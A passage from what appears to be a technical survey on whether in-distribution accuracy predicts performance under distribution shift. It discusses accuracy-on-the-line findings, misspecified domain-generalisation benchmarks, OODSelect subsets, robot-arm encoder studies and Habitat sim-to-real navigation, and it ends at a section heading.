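The clearest exception is Camelyon17-WILDS, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue. The classifier predicts whether a patch contains tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so differences between random seeds do not fully explain it.

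Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) mentions artefacts of staining and sample collection as features that work on the training hospitals and may hurt accuracy elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found that strong *data augmentation*, which alters the training pictures at random, considerably reduced the scatter but did not eliminate it. They also considered that patches from one slide resemble each other, so a large test set may contain few independent examples. When they simulated this with near-copies of CIFAR-10 pictures, OOD accuracy became more variable, especially when the near-copies were in the test set rather than the training set. Part of the Camelyon17 scatter could therefore be measurement noise, like the noise in an agent's average return that running more episodes would reduce.

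The linear correlation was also weak for CIFAR-10 models tested on pictures with independent Gaussian noise in every pixel, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in real pictures, R² rose to 0.93. They tried this noise because a small mathematical model had predicted the difference.

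### Why there might be a line at all

In the model, a picture is a list of d numbers, x, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Within each class, x is normally distributed around the mean yμ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θ·x. If θ has length 1, then

acc_ID = Φ(θ·μ / σ)

The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ and σ to γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Putting these into the same formula gives

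Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + β θ·Δ / (γσ)

α/γ is the same for every classifier, so on probit axes the classifiers lie on a line with that slope, except for deviations caused by the θ·Δ term. This term is tiny when d is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given direction. Its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.003 for the 100,000 dimensions that Miller and colleagues simulated. With their slope of 0.7, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy has 87.5% accuracy after the shift, and one with 80% has 72%. Nearest-neighbour and random-feature classifiers, which the proof does not cover, followed the same line in the simulation.

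The line depends on Δ being independent of θ. If an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the shift, θ·Δ can be large and can vary between classifiers. Pretraining on other data can also break the independence, since those data may contain information about the shift. The line also fails when the shift changes the shape of the scatter around the class means, as happens when independent pixel noise is added to photographs.

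Miller and colleagues offer the two-Gaussian model only as a starting point, and real photographs do not fit it. The results of the noise experiment matched a prediction it made. The researchers leave open which shifts produce a line for models trained in the ordinary way.

### Underspecification

A year earlier, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) had described what looks like the opposite problem, in which models with similar ID performance can differ after a shift, even if only their random seeds differ. Miller and colleagues cite it among the studies that found such differences.

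Both findings can hold for the same models because they concern different comparisons. The fitted line describes how OOD accuracy changes across the whole range of ID accuracy, while underspecification concerns the scatter among models with the same ID accuracy. For the brightness shift, R² is 0.94, so the residual standard deviation is √0.06, or about a quarter, of the standard deviation of OOD probits. If the standard deviation of OOD probits is 0.5, models with identical ID accuracy and an OOD accuracy of about 84% still differ in OOD accuracy by a standard deviation of roughly 3 percentage points. This difference matters mainly when choosing among shortlisted models.

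Underspecification, like robustness, depends on the shift. CIFAR-10 models with equal ID accuracy have almost the same accuracy on foggy images, but their accuracy differs widely under independent pixel noise. The training procedure did not determine how a model should treat pixel noise, and the fog test could not reveal this. On Camelyon17, the scatter in OOD accuracy is so wide that ID accuracy is nearly useless for choosing among the best models.

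### The charge that the benchmarks miss their target

The dispute grew out of a puzzle in *domain generalisation*, the study of how to train models that work on data from new sources, or *domains*, such as a different hospital or style of drawing. Many methods try to stop a model from relying on *spurious correlations*, cues that correlate with the label in the training data but not in every domain. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine algorithms on DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets they built. Plain training, which only minimises the average error on the training data, matched the best results on every dataset once they implemented it carefully. Findings of this kind have cast doubt on the promise that causal modelling would make AI generalise robustly. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) set out to answer this challenge in *A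 Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*.

Spurious cues can still cause harm. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to find collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with the condition had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue. Such a model could miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

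Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute the puzzle to the tests. They argue that many popular benchmarks are *misspecified*, meaning that the shift from training to test domains does not disturb the spurious cues enough to hurt a model that uses them. If the new hospital also photographs its patients after the tube is in, the model that looks for tubes will do well there. A method that ignores tubes loses a useful cue without gaining anything, so plain training performs better.

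*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, states that for a good test, the association between the non-causal cue and the label must either reverse in the test domain or become weak enough relative to the noise. The researchers show that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

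A small extension of the Gaussian model makes the argument concrete. Suppose a classifier uses two features, a core feature such as the outline of the lung and a cue such as the tube. In training, both have mean y and independent noise with standard deviation 1. The classifier weights them by w_core and w_cue, whose squares add up to 1. In the test domain the cue's mean changes to ky, so

acc_ID = Φ(w_core + w_cue)

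acc_OOD = Φ(w_core + k w_cue)

Three classifiers that differ in their weights then have these accuracies:

| w_core, w_cue | ID | Cue slightly weaker (k = 0.8) | Cue uninformative (k = 0) | Cue reversed (k = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.96, 0.28 | 89% | 88% | 83% | 75% |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 92% | 90% | 79% | 58% |

Rho between ID and OOD accuracy is 1 with the slightly weaker cue and −1 with the uninformative or reversed cue. Here the cue is "sufficiently weak" when k is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Above that value, the classifier with the highest possible ID accuracy, which gives the two features equal weight, is more accurate on OOD data than the one that ignores the cue. The classifier that looks for tubes would therefore still do better in a test domain where the cue keeps half its strength.

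If a well-specified test cannot show a strong positive correlation, a benchmark that does show one is not well-specified. The inference is valid, but it requires classifiers that differ in how much they rely on the cue. For example, three networks might all get 0.6 from the cue but 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 from the core feature, because some extract the outline of the lung better than others. Their ID accuracies would be 92%, 95% and 96%. If the cue reversed, these would fall to 58%, 66% and 73%, in the same order. Rho would be 1 even though the shift greatly reduced every network's accuracy. Models trained in the ordinary way on the same data could easily be this similar in how much they rely on the cue.

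Conversely, a weak or negative correlation does not prove that a benchmark tests for spurious cues, because noise in the scores weakens any correlation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant "nuisance" features can together be enough to make the correlation negative.

### Which datasets pass

ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, meets the reversal condition by construction. The relation between colour and label is +90% and +80% in two of its domains and −90% in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that baseline methods had high accuracy on the two positive domains and poor accuracy on the reversed one. Adding a domain with a relation of −80% brought the worst result much closer to the typical one. Whether the dataset is a fair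 test of spurious cues therefore depends on which domains the tester holds out.

Most natural datasets fail the criterion set by the misspecification argument. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a suite of real-world shifts, and Stanford HAI reports that many of the commonly used ones show accuracy on the line. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied several of these datasets and found Pearson correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 on the probit scale for seven combinations of dataset and test domain. By the same criterion, none of these full test sets is a good test of spurious cues.

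The corresponding values of rho are lower, from 0.48 to 0.90. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, Pearson's r is 0.95 and rho is 0.61. A gap this wide suggests that a minority of weak models produces much of the linear correlation, as walker F did for the six walkers. The correlation is less useful for choosing among the better VLCS models than an r of 0.95 implies.

Camelyon17 is hard to categorize. Miller and colleagues found no clear trend in it, while Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 for one held-out hospital and 0.80 for another, with rho values of 0.81 and 0.48. The two groups trained different populations of models, and only the later group treated the hospitals as separate tests. A dataset can therefore be called "misspecified" only for a particular split and set of models.

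### Looking inside the average

The second study also asks what a high correlation can hide. OOD accuracy is an average over test examples, and better models could do worse on some of them while doing better on the rest. The researchers' method, OODSelect, searches for such examples in four steps:

1. Train many models on the ID data, between 710 and 4,200 for each dataset, and record each model's ID accuracy.
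2. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each OOD example, containing 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Give each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

   correlation(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − Σ s_j)²

   where S is the number of examples wanted and λ sets the penalty for selecting more or fewer.
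4. Measure the correlation on the selected examples with models that played no part in the selection. The researchers used 60% of the models to select, 20% to choose among versions of the selection and 20% for this final test.

They counted a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The largest subsets that met this threshold were:

| Dataset and OOD part | r, all examples | rho, all examples | Largest reversed subset | r, subset | rho, subset |
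|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new institution | 0.85 | 0.84 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments, toxic online comments | 0.98 | 0.90 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, one photo collection | 0.95 | 0.61 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
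| Terra Incognita, new wildlife camera | 0.89 | 0.60 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 0.67 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

For hospital 5 and the sketches, rho on the selected subset is still positive. The researchers say their conclusions are the same with either coefficient, which is true for the chest X-rays. For hospital 5 and the sketches, though, the order of most models did not reverse, and the negative Pearson value probably comes from a few outlying models.

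### Could the selection create the reversal?

A search through tens of thousands of examples for ones that better models get wrong will always find some, if only by luck. Step 4 guards against this, because if better models were at least as likely as worse ones to be right on every example, no choice of examples would give a persistent negative correlation in new models. Random subsets of the same sizes kept a clearly positive Pearson correlation in nearly every case, for instance 0.84 with 55,000 X-rays. The researchers also selected examples with some architecture families and tested with others, which changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusion. The reversal is therefore real for models of this kind on these examples.

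The size of a subset is harder to interpret. Suppose a test set has 100 pictures. On 30 of them accuracy rises from 60% for weak models to 90% for strong ones, on 10 it falls from 60% to 30%, and on the other 60 every model scores 80%. Over the full set, strong models get 78% and weak ones 72%. Without the 30 pictures on which strong models do better, weak models lead by 77% to 73%. The remaining pictures form a "reversed" subset with 70% of the data, even though strong models do worse on only 10% of the full set. The 77% for chest X-rays could include a similar share of pictures on which weak and strong models do equally well.

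Better models may fail on the examples that do reverse because of a spurious cue or because the labels are wrong, since a model that recognises the disease will disagree with a mistaken label more often than a poor model does. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue against general difficulty, including label noise, as the explanation because the most frequently misclassified examples show a correlation near zero. But in their full results, the correlation is −0.44 for the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays and −0.74 for the 2,500 most misclassified patches from hospital 5. In the smallest sets of this kind it is exactly zero, probably because every model gets every example wrong, so accuracy doesn't vary between models.

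Vision-language models provide better evidence that wrong labels don't explain the reversal. These models can classify pictures from a description of the classes without training on the dataset, and their correlations on the selected examples were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. Wrong labels should have penalised the better of these models too, so the reversal seems to depend on what the other models learned from the ID data. The researchers caution against concluding that vision-language models are immune to spurious cues. Both sets of examples are ID for a vision-language model if its training data included the public datasets, and neither is if it trained on neither set.

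It is only partly clear what the subsets have in common. In Terra Incognita, the search left out bobcats in daylight at the centre of the frame and kept animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared. Among the X-rays, one category of pleural conditions (diseases of the lining of the lungs) made up 68% of the selected examples, compared with 61% of the whole set. The share of images with support devices, such as tubes, also changed by more than chance would explain, but with tens of thousands of images even a modest difference is statistically significant. The researchers asked language models to describe the subsets but found the descriptions unreliable.

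They also did not test the selection on new examples. A hospital has no rule for telling whether a new X-ray belongs to the group on which the better model is more likely to be wrong. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* suggests that organisations should use such subsets to improve a model for their own setting, which will be much easier where they can use patient records to explain who is in each subset.

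### When a strong correlation is useful news

A strong correlation can still help someone choose a model. Miller and colleagues point out that if a lab expects shifts like the one in the benchmark, it can pick the best model for the shifted data by picking the best one on the ID test. They also found that linear trends tend to occur together across shifts. CIFAR-10 models followed a linear trend on two re-created test sets and on two sets from other sources, so a linear trend on one shift is some reason to expect one on a similar shift.

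For the X-rays, where rho is 0.84, a hospital that resembles the new institution and has no labelled images of its own can reasonably choose a model by ID accuracy. It should still want to know about patients for whom the models rank differently, since the average does not show this. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues stress that a cue can persist in both training and test data because it reflects a lasting association in society, such as that between occupation and gender. Models that use the cue then keep scoring well but fail people who do not fit the pattern.

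The two camps largely want benchmarks for different purposes. The misspecification argument is convincing for comparing methods meant to ignore cues, because a benchmark that never disturbs the cues is a poor test of those methods. The same benchmark may be a good guide to performance under shifts that leave the cues alone. Stanford HAI describes misspecified benchmarks as representing an ideal setting, in which ordinary machine learning excels by default, and some real deployments resemble that setting.

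Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend that researchers in domain generalisation prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This makes sense for comparing methods, but if the field keeps only benchmarks on which ID rankings fail, those benchmarks will exaggerate how often the rankings fail. To estimate how well ID scores predict performance under shift in general, researchers need a sample of shifts chosen for their resemblance to real use, regardless of their correlations.

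Where there is a line, it also serves as a baseline for robustness. Miller and colleagues suggest that a method said to improve robustness should produce models above the line, with higher OOD accuracy than their ID accuracy predicts. Like the generalisation gap, height above the line can mislead on its own, because a classifier that answers at random half the time can fall above a probit line.

### From pictures to agents

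Most of the reasoning about cues also applies to agents. If every test environment leaves a misleading cue intact, a high rho between J_ID and J_OOD cannot show that agents don't rely on it. For example, agents that scored near the maximum in the video game CoinRun had learned the wrong goal.

OODSelect also has a natural counterpart in reinforcement learning. A tester can replace the table of right and wrong answers with a table of returns, with one row per agent and one column per test environment. An average over 500 thigh lengths might hide a band of lengths in which the walkers with higher training returns do worse. The tester could describe this subset more easily than the radiologists could describe theirs, because each environment's thigh length is known. The tester could then check the pattern on new environments in the same band, a check on fresh examples that the X-ray study lacks.

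The Gaussian explanation of the line applies less easily to agents. Every classifier faces the same test because its answer to one picture has no effect on the next, whereas an agent's actions determine which states it meets. With the longer thigh, a walker that leans far forward reaches poses that a more upright one never does, so each policy in effect undergoes its own shift even though the tester changed only one number. In the model's notation, Δ then depends on θ, which the proof does not allow. A line could still appear for agents, but this theorem gives no reason to expect one.

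Errors also accumulate over an episode. Suppose walker A keeps its balance with probability 0.9990 at each step and walker B with probability 0.9985. A gets through 1,000 steps without falling 37% of the time and B 22% of the time. If the longer thigh lowers the probabilities to 0.9975 for A and 0.9980 for B, A finishes 8% of its episodes and B 14%. B now ranks above A, although they differ by only 0.05 percentage points per step, a gap that would be too small to detect in a test of single decisions.

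An agent's influence over which states it visits can also protect it. A policy that takes short steps may stay close to the poses it practised and so lose little return under a shift that would have hurt it in other poses.

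## Robot reaching and pushing: 11,520 policies under two kinds of shift

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, trained 11,520 robot policies and correlated their returns before and after a shift. Returns before the shift predicted returns after it when the change was new only to the policy, but not when it was also new to the network that processes the camera images.

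### How the researchers built the agents

The robot is a finger with three joints above a bowl-shaped stage that holds a cube. In the *reaching* task, the fingertip must touch the cube, which sits in a random place in each episode. In the *pushing* task, the finger must push the cube to a target position.

Each agent consists of an *encoder* and a policy. The encoder compresses each camera image into ten numbers. The policy takes these numbers, the joint angles and velocities and, in pushing, the target position, and outputs a movement for the three joints. The policy's only information about the cube's position therefore comes from the encoder.

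The researchers built and scored the agents in five steps:

1. They trained 240 encoders on simulated images of the scene. Each encoder is one half of a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses an image and a decoder tries to reconstruct it. There were 24 configurations with ten seeds each. Half of the configurations added random noise to the training images.
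2. They froze the encoders, so that later training could not change them.
3. They trained policies on top of the encoders with soft actor-critic (SAC), which looks for a policy with a high return while keeping its actions varied. For reaching they used 20 seeds per encoder, which makes 4,800 policies. Pushing takes about ten times as much computation, so they used only 96 of the encoders with 10 seeds each, which makes 960.
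4. They repeated both sets of runs with *L1 regularisation*, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights in the first layer. The penalty drives weights towards zero and so encourages a policy to ignore inputs it doesn't need. The repetition doubled the 5,760 policies to 11,520.
5. They scored each policy over 200 episodes per setting, with the cube in a random position each time.

The policies took about 87 years of processor time to train and test, or roughly 66 hours each.

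In reaching, the reward at step t is

r_t = −750 (d_t − d_{t−1})

where d_t is the distance between fingertip and cube. When the rewards are added up, all the intermediate distances cancel, and the return is 750 times the difference between the first distance and the last. It measures only how much closer the fingertip ends than it began. The pushing reward also pays for moving the cube towards the target, and at each step it adds the fraction by which the cube overlaps the target. An episode has roughly 330 steps, so a policy that delivers the cube early can collect a few hundred points more than one that delivers it late.

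### Two ways for a colour to be new

The cube comes in twelve colours, evenly spaced around the colour wheel. The colour has no bearing on either task. The researchers divided the colours into three groups of four:

| Colours | Used to train the encoder | Used to train the policy | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | Yes | Yes | ID |
| Second four | Yes | No | OOD1 |
| Last four | No | No | OOD2 |

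Both OOD settings change the observations but not the physics. In OOD1 the encoder has been trained on the colour, so its ten numbers should locate the cube as accurately as before, and only the part that reflects colour is unfamiliar to the policy. In OOD2 the encoder's numbers may be wrong.

The researchers also replaced the cube with a sphere and ran some policies on a real robot. Both count as OOD2, because the encoders were trained only on simulated images of cubes.

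### What the returns showed

On both tasks, ID return correlated with OOD1 return, especially among the policies with L1 regularisation. ID return did not correlate with OOD2 return on either task. OOD1 and OOD2 returns correlated moderately with each other, with or without regularisation.

Someone choosing among these policies could therefore use the ordinary benchmark score only if the new cubes had a colour from the encoder's training images. An observer would see just a different cube colour in either case, so a tester describing the shift has to report which data trained each part of the agent as well as the new colours.

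The missing correlation matters because the policies did not all do equally well in OOD2. Träuble and colleagues report that every policy brought the finger within 5 cm of a sphere in familiar colours on average, and almost 70% did so when the sphere had OOD2 colours. If ID return is as uninformative here as it was for the cube, the policy with the best benchmark score has about a three in ten chance of staying more than 5 cm away on average.

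L1 regularisation generally improved performance under both shifts, most clearly in OOD1, but it lowered ID return, negligibly in reaching and substantially in pushing. Higher ID return went with higher OOD1 return within both the regularised and unregularised groups, but comparing the two groups showed the opposite relationship. A lab that used ID return to decide whether to regularise would decide against it, and would probably end up with policies that cope less well with new colours. Pooling the two groups would also have lowered the correlation between ID and OOD1 return.

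### Testing the encoder instead of the policy

If policies do badly in OOD2 because of faulty encoder output, a direct test of the encoder should predict their returns. The researchers tested this with a *proxy task*, a task that stands in for another that takes more compute. They trained small networks to predict properties of the scene, such as the cube's position and the joint angles, from the encoder's ten numbers. The training images showed the cube in the colours used for policy training. The researchers then measured the prediction error on images with shifted colours, leaving out the error in predicting colour itself. The proxy score is the negative of this error, so higher is better.

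Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, gives the rank correlations between several measures of the encoder and the policies' returns. These are the values without regularisation:

| Measure of the encoder | Reaching, OOD1 | Reaching, OOD2 | Pushing, OOD1 | Pushing, OOD2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the VAE's own training objective | 0.43 | −0.03 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
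| Prediction accuracy on familiar images | 0.32 | −0.17 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Proxy score, OOD1 colours | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Proxy score, OOD2 colours | 0.03 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.78 |
| Proxy score, photographs of the real robot | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.75 |

With L1, the correlation between the OOD2 proxy score and OOD2 return rises to 0.89 for reaching and 0.85 for pushing.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rho of 0.80 means that for two encoders picked at random, the one with the better proxy score leads to the higher OOD2 return about four times in five. Choosing by ID return would pick the better encoder only about half the time.

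The proxy score predicts OOD return where ID return does not, because the score is itself an OOD test. But the proxy score for OOD1 colours is nearly useless for predicting OOD2 return, and vice versa, so a lab still needs labelled images from the shifted setting or a similar one. The prediction task takes about a thousandth of the computation needed to learn reaching. The real photographs work fairly well as a substitute for images in the simulated OOD2 colours, which suggests that some encoders are more robust than others to several kinds of unfamiliar image.

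### Why the link breaks in OOD2

The separate prediction errors show which variables the encoder must capture accurately for the policies to work. For reaching, OOD2 return has a correlation of 0.84 with the proxy score for each of the cube's two position coordinates, but only 0.33, 0.28 and 0.02 with the scores for the three joint angles. The policy gets the joint angles directly from the robot, so the encoder's errors in them hardly matter, but an error in the cube's position sends the finger to the wrong place.

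Some of the errors are visible in the decoders' reconstructions, which show what information the encoder passed on. When the input contained a cube in an unfamiliar colour, the decoder reconstructed it in one of the training colours, often with the wrong rotation. Dittadi found these failures most likely when the new colour was far from any training colour, such as yellow. Encoders trained with noisy images did much better.

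A simple model shows how such errors can remove the correlation even though the policies' skill at moving the finger still matters. Suppose a policy's final distance from the cube is the sum of an ordinary error, which is the same in every setting, and an extra error caused by the new colour. If the two are independent, and have standard deviations s and e across policies, then

correlation between ID and OOD return = s / √(s² + e²)

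The formula applies to reaching returns because they depend linearly on the final distance. Suppose s is 2 mm. If the new colour adds errors with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the correlation is 0.89. If the standard deviation is 15 mm, the correlation falls to 0.13, because the encoder's errors are then much larger than the differences in skill between policies.

The researchers' tests of partly trained reaching policies fit this account. A policy's control improves during training while its frozen encoder stays the same, so encoder errors should account for a growing share of the differences in OOD2 return. Without regularisation, the correlation between the OOD2 proxy score and OOD2 return was 0.43 after 20,000 training steps, 0.72 after 50,000, 0.74 after 100,000 and 0.80 after 400,000, when training ended. The correlation between the VAE's training objective and OOD2 return fell from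 0.22 to −0.03. An encoder that does well on the VAE's training objective apparently helps a policy learn faster, which affects returns in every setting early in training but later stops mattering in OOD2.

The model is too simple in one respect. If the extra errors in OOD1 and OOD2 were unrelated, the numbers above would imply a correlation of only about 0.12 between returns in the two settings, but the observed correlation was moderate. ID return must therefore fail to capture something that affects both. The policy's own sensitivity to unfamiliar input is a likelier candidate than the encoder's accuracy, which is probably not the cause because neither proxy score predicts return under the other shift. Two policies that use the same encoder can differ in this sensitivity. This would be another case of underspecification, because training with four colours does little to determine how a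 policy reacts to a fifth.

The effect of L1 on the OOD1 correlation also makes sense if the penalty reduces this sensitivity. Dittadi removed the part of OOD1 return that the encoder's accuracy on familiar images could predict, then correlated the rest with the OOD1 proxy score. The correlation was 0.36 for reaching and 0.48 for pushing without L1, and −0.11 and 0.07 with it. So for regularised policies, the proxy score adds almost nothing to accuracy on familiar images as a predictor of OOD1 return. That accuracy also affects ID return, so ID and OOD1 returns should agree more closely when L1 is used.

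The proxy task is an imperfect stand-in for the robot tasks, however. The same group had earlier studied *disentanglement*, the degree to which each of the encoder's numbers describes a single property of the scene. For the small prediction networks, perfectly disentangled encoders reliably gave low errors in OOD1. For the robot policies, disentanglement correlated only weakly with OOD1 return in reaching, and adjusting for the encoder's ordinary accuracy removed the correlation. An encoder property that helps on the proxy task can therefore fail to help on a robot task, which is a reason to check a proxy score against at least some real policies before relying on it.

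### Could near-perfect scores explain the result?

Every reaching policy scored almost perfectly in training conditions, so a ceiling effect is an obvious alternative explanation. ID return may have failed to predict OOD2 return because the ID ranking was mostly noise.

The noise would come from the starting distance, which affects the reaching return and varies with the random position of the cube. If that distance has a standard deviation of 5 cm, this alone makes single-episode returns vary by about 37.5 points and 200-episode averages by about 2.7 points. A 3.5 mm difference in average final distance also changes the return by about 2.7 points. Policies that finish within a few millimetres of one another would therefore be hard to rank, unless the tester used the same 200 cube positions for all of them.

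Pushing is a better test than reaching because its scores were more spread out, although almost all the pushing policies learned the task satisfactorily. As in reaching, ID return correlated with OOD1 return but not with OOD2 return. If the ceiling had been the main cause of the missing OOD2 correlation, the correlation should have appeared in pushing, where scores varied more.

The reaching results also count against the rival explanation, because a ranking that was pure noise could not have predicted OOD1 return, as this one did. The attenuation formula gives a rough estimate of how much noise could have lowered the correlation. It implies that a score's correlation with any other quantity cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Without L1, ID return had a correlation of 0.57 with the OOD1 proxy score, and OOD2 return had a correlation of 0.80 with the OOD2 proxy score.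 If the true correlation between ID and OOD2 return were 0.8, the observed one should therefore have been at least 0.8 × 0.57 × 0.80, or about 0.36. With 240 encoders, a correlation that large would have been clearly different from zero.

The ceiling could still hide a weak relationship. A true correlation of 0.2 might appear as 0.09, which would be easy to miss, but a relationship that weak would be of little use to someone choosing a policy.

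### On the real robot

The researchers then ran 960 of the reaching policies, ten for each of 96 encoders, on the physical robot without further training. The cube was red, a colour used in policy training, but real photographs differ enough from simulated images to put the encoder out of distribution. Many policies came close to the cube.

Real-world performance correlated positively with return in the simulated OOD2 setting and with the OOD2 proxy score, and more strongly with the proxy score on real photographs. Träuble and colleagues do not list ID return among the predictors. A simulator can therefore help in choosing policies for the real robot, but the useful score comes from a simulated test with unfamiliar colours, even though the real cube had a familiar one. The simulated colour change apparently tests more generally whether an encoder copes with images unlike its training data.

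Each policy was tested with only two cube positions on the real robot, compared with 200 episodes in simulation. Each policy's score is therefore noisy, so the true correlations are probably higher than the measured ones. But two positions also cover little of the stage, so a policy that does well at both may do worse elsewhere.

The VAE's reconstruction quality on simulated images had a weak but statistically significant correlation with performance on the real robot, but almost none with return in the simulated OOD2 colours. Performance under one shift helps predict performance under the other, but the two shifts are not interchangeable.

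In a further test, the researchers chose 50 policies whose encoders had high proxy scores on real photographs, and gave them green and blue cubes. About 80% of them brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube. Selection by proxy score can therefore produce a set of mostly usable policies, but we can't tell how much the selection helped because the test had no comparison group of policies chosen at random or by ID return. For pushing, the researchers ran a few selected policies and recorded successful episodes, which shows that transfer is possible but provides little evidence about ranking.

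Dittadi suggests using these correlations to save work. A lab would first score all its encoders on labelled photographs of the real robot and keep the best. It would then train policies only on those encoders, discard any policies that do badly in a simulated OOD2 setting, and run the rest on the robot. Most of the saving comes from the first step, since each rejected encoder would otherwise have needed many policies trained on it.

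### Which agents and shifts the result covers

The evidence is weaker than the number 11,520 suggests, because the policies share encoders. In pushing, 960 policies without L1 use only 96 encoders. If each encoder counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the rho of 0.78 is about 0.67 to 0.86. Encoders of the same configuration may also resemble one another. In the worst case, only the 24 configurations are independent, and the interval widens to 0.51 to 0.91, which is still clearly positive.

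It is harder to show that a correlation is absent. For pushing, a sample correlation of exactly zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2 if there are 96 independent encoders, and from about −0.4 to 0.4 if there are only 24. The finding that ID return does not predict OOD2 return is therefore firmer for reaching, which used all 240 encoders, though reaching is also the task with the ceiling problem.

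Half of the encoder configurations were trained with noisy images, which made the encoders considerably more robust in OOD2. Part of the high correlation between proxy score and OOD2 return may therefore reflect the difference between encoders trained with and without noise. A lab that already trains all its encoders with noise would be choosing from a narrower range of scores, where the correlation is probably lower.

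All the policies learned with SAC, and all the encoders were VAEs. The study therefore tests whether ID return can help in choosing among encoders and seeds, but not whether it can help in choosing among learning algorithms. Träuble and colleagues expect their results to hold for other algorithms because two common alternatives, TD3 and PPO, had performed about as well as SAC on a similar pushing task. But those agents received the exact state of the scene and needed no encoder, so their similar average returns are weak evidence about how the algorithms' rankings would change when an encoder fails.

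The shifts are also narrow. The simulated results for the cube come from a single robot and one division of twelve colours, with only four in the OOD2 group. A different division could make OOD2 easier or harder, depending on how close the new colours are to the old ones. None of the simulated shifts changed the physics. A heavier cube, for example, would test the policy's control without affecting the encoder's accuracy, so there is no reason to expect the same pattern.

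Many agents that learn from images train the encoder and the policy together on the same data. OOD1 does not exist for these agents, because any colour that is new to the policy is also new to the encoder. OOD2 is the closer match, and in this study ID return did not help predict OOD2 return. The robot-arm returns that Wibowo and colleagues tabulated are consistent with this, with a rho of −0.21 after a change of background, but seven methods are too few to confirm it.

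## Indoor navigation: a simulator's ranking checked against a real robot

The study of robot reaching and pushing left open whether a policy's ordinary simulated return predicts its performance on a real robot. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Are We Making Real Progress in Simulated Environments?*, compared simulated and real scores for agents that find their way around a room. Their nine models ranked differently in simulation than in reality, and they traced the difference to a fault in the simulator that let agents slide along walls.

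### The same room in simulation and reality

The simulator, Habitat, lets agents move through 3D scans of real buildings. Its developers have used it to run a series of contests called the Habitat Challenge. The 2019 task was *PointGoal navigation*, in which an agent starts in an unfamiliar building and must reach a point given as a distance and a direction. The agent has a camera and a sensor that reports its exact position and heading. In the version that Kadian and colleagues used, the agent can move forward 25 cm, turn 30° left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal. An episode fails after 200 steps. The researchers allowed at most 40 collisions, to protect the robot.

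The real robot was a LoCoBot, a small wheeled machine with a depth camera. Position estimates from its own motion sensors were off by about 40 cm, so the researchers added a laser scanner, which cut the error to about 7 cm.

They put cardboard boxes in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres in three arrangements, from easy to hard, then scanned each arrangement and loaded the scan into Habitat. Each of the nine models drove the same five routes through each arrangement three times, in the simulator and in the room. The 405 real runs took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total. The simulated runs took less than a minute.

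All nine models had trained in scans of 72 other buildings, so the laboratory was new to them in both tests. The only shift between the tests is therefore from simulated to real cameras, motors and collisions. A contest entrant who wants to predict real performance faces a wider shift, because the contest score also comes from different buildings.

The models shared a network design and a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Three received depth readings, three colour images, and three depth estimated from colour images. Within each group, the models differed in whether the training simulator allowed sliding and in how much *actuation noise* (random error in the agent's movements) it added. The researchers wanted the models to span a wide range of performance, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation.

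### The scores and the coefficient

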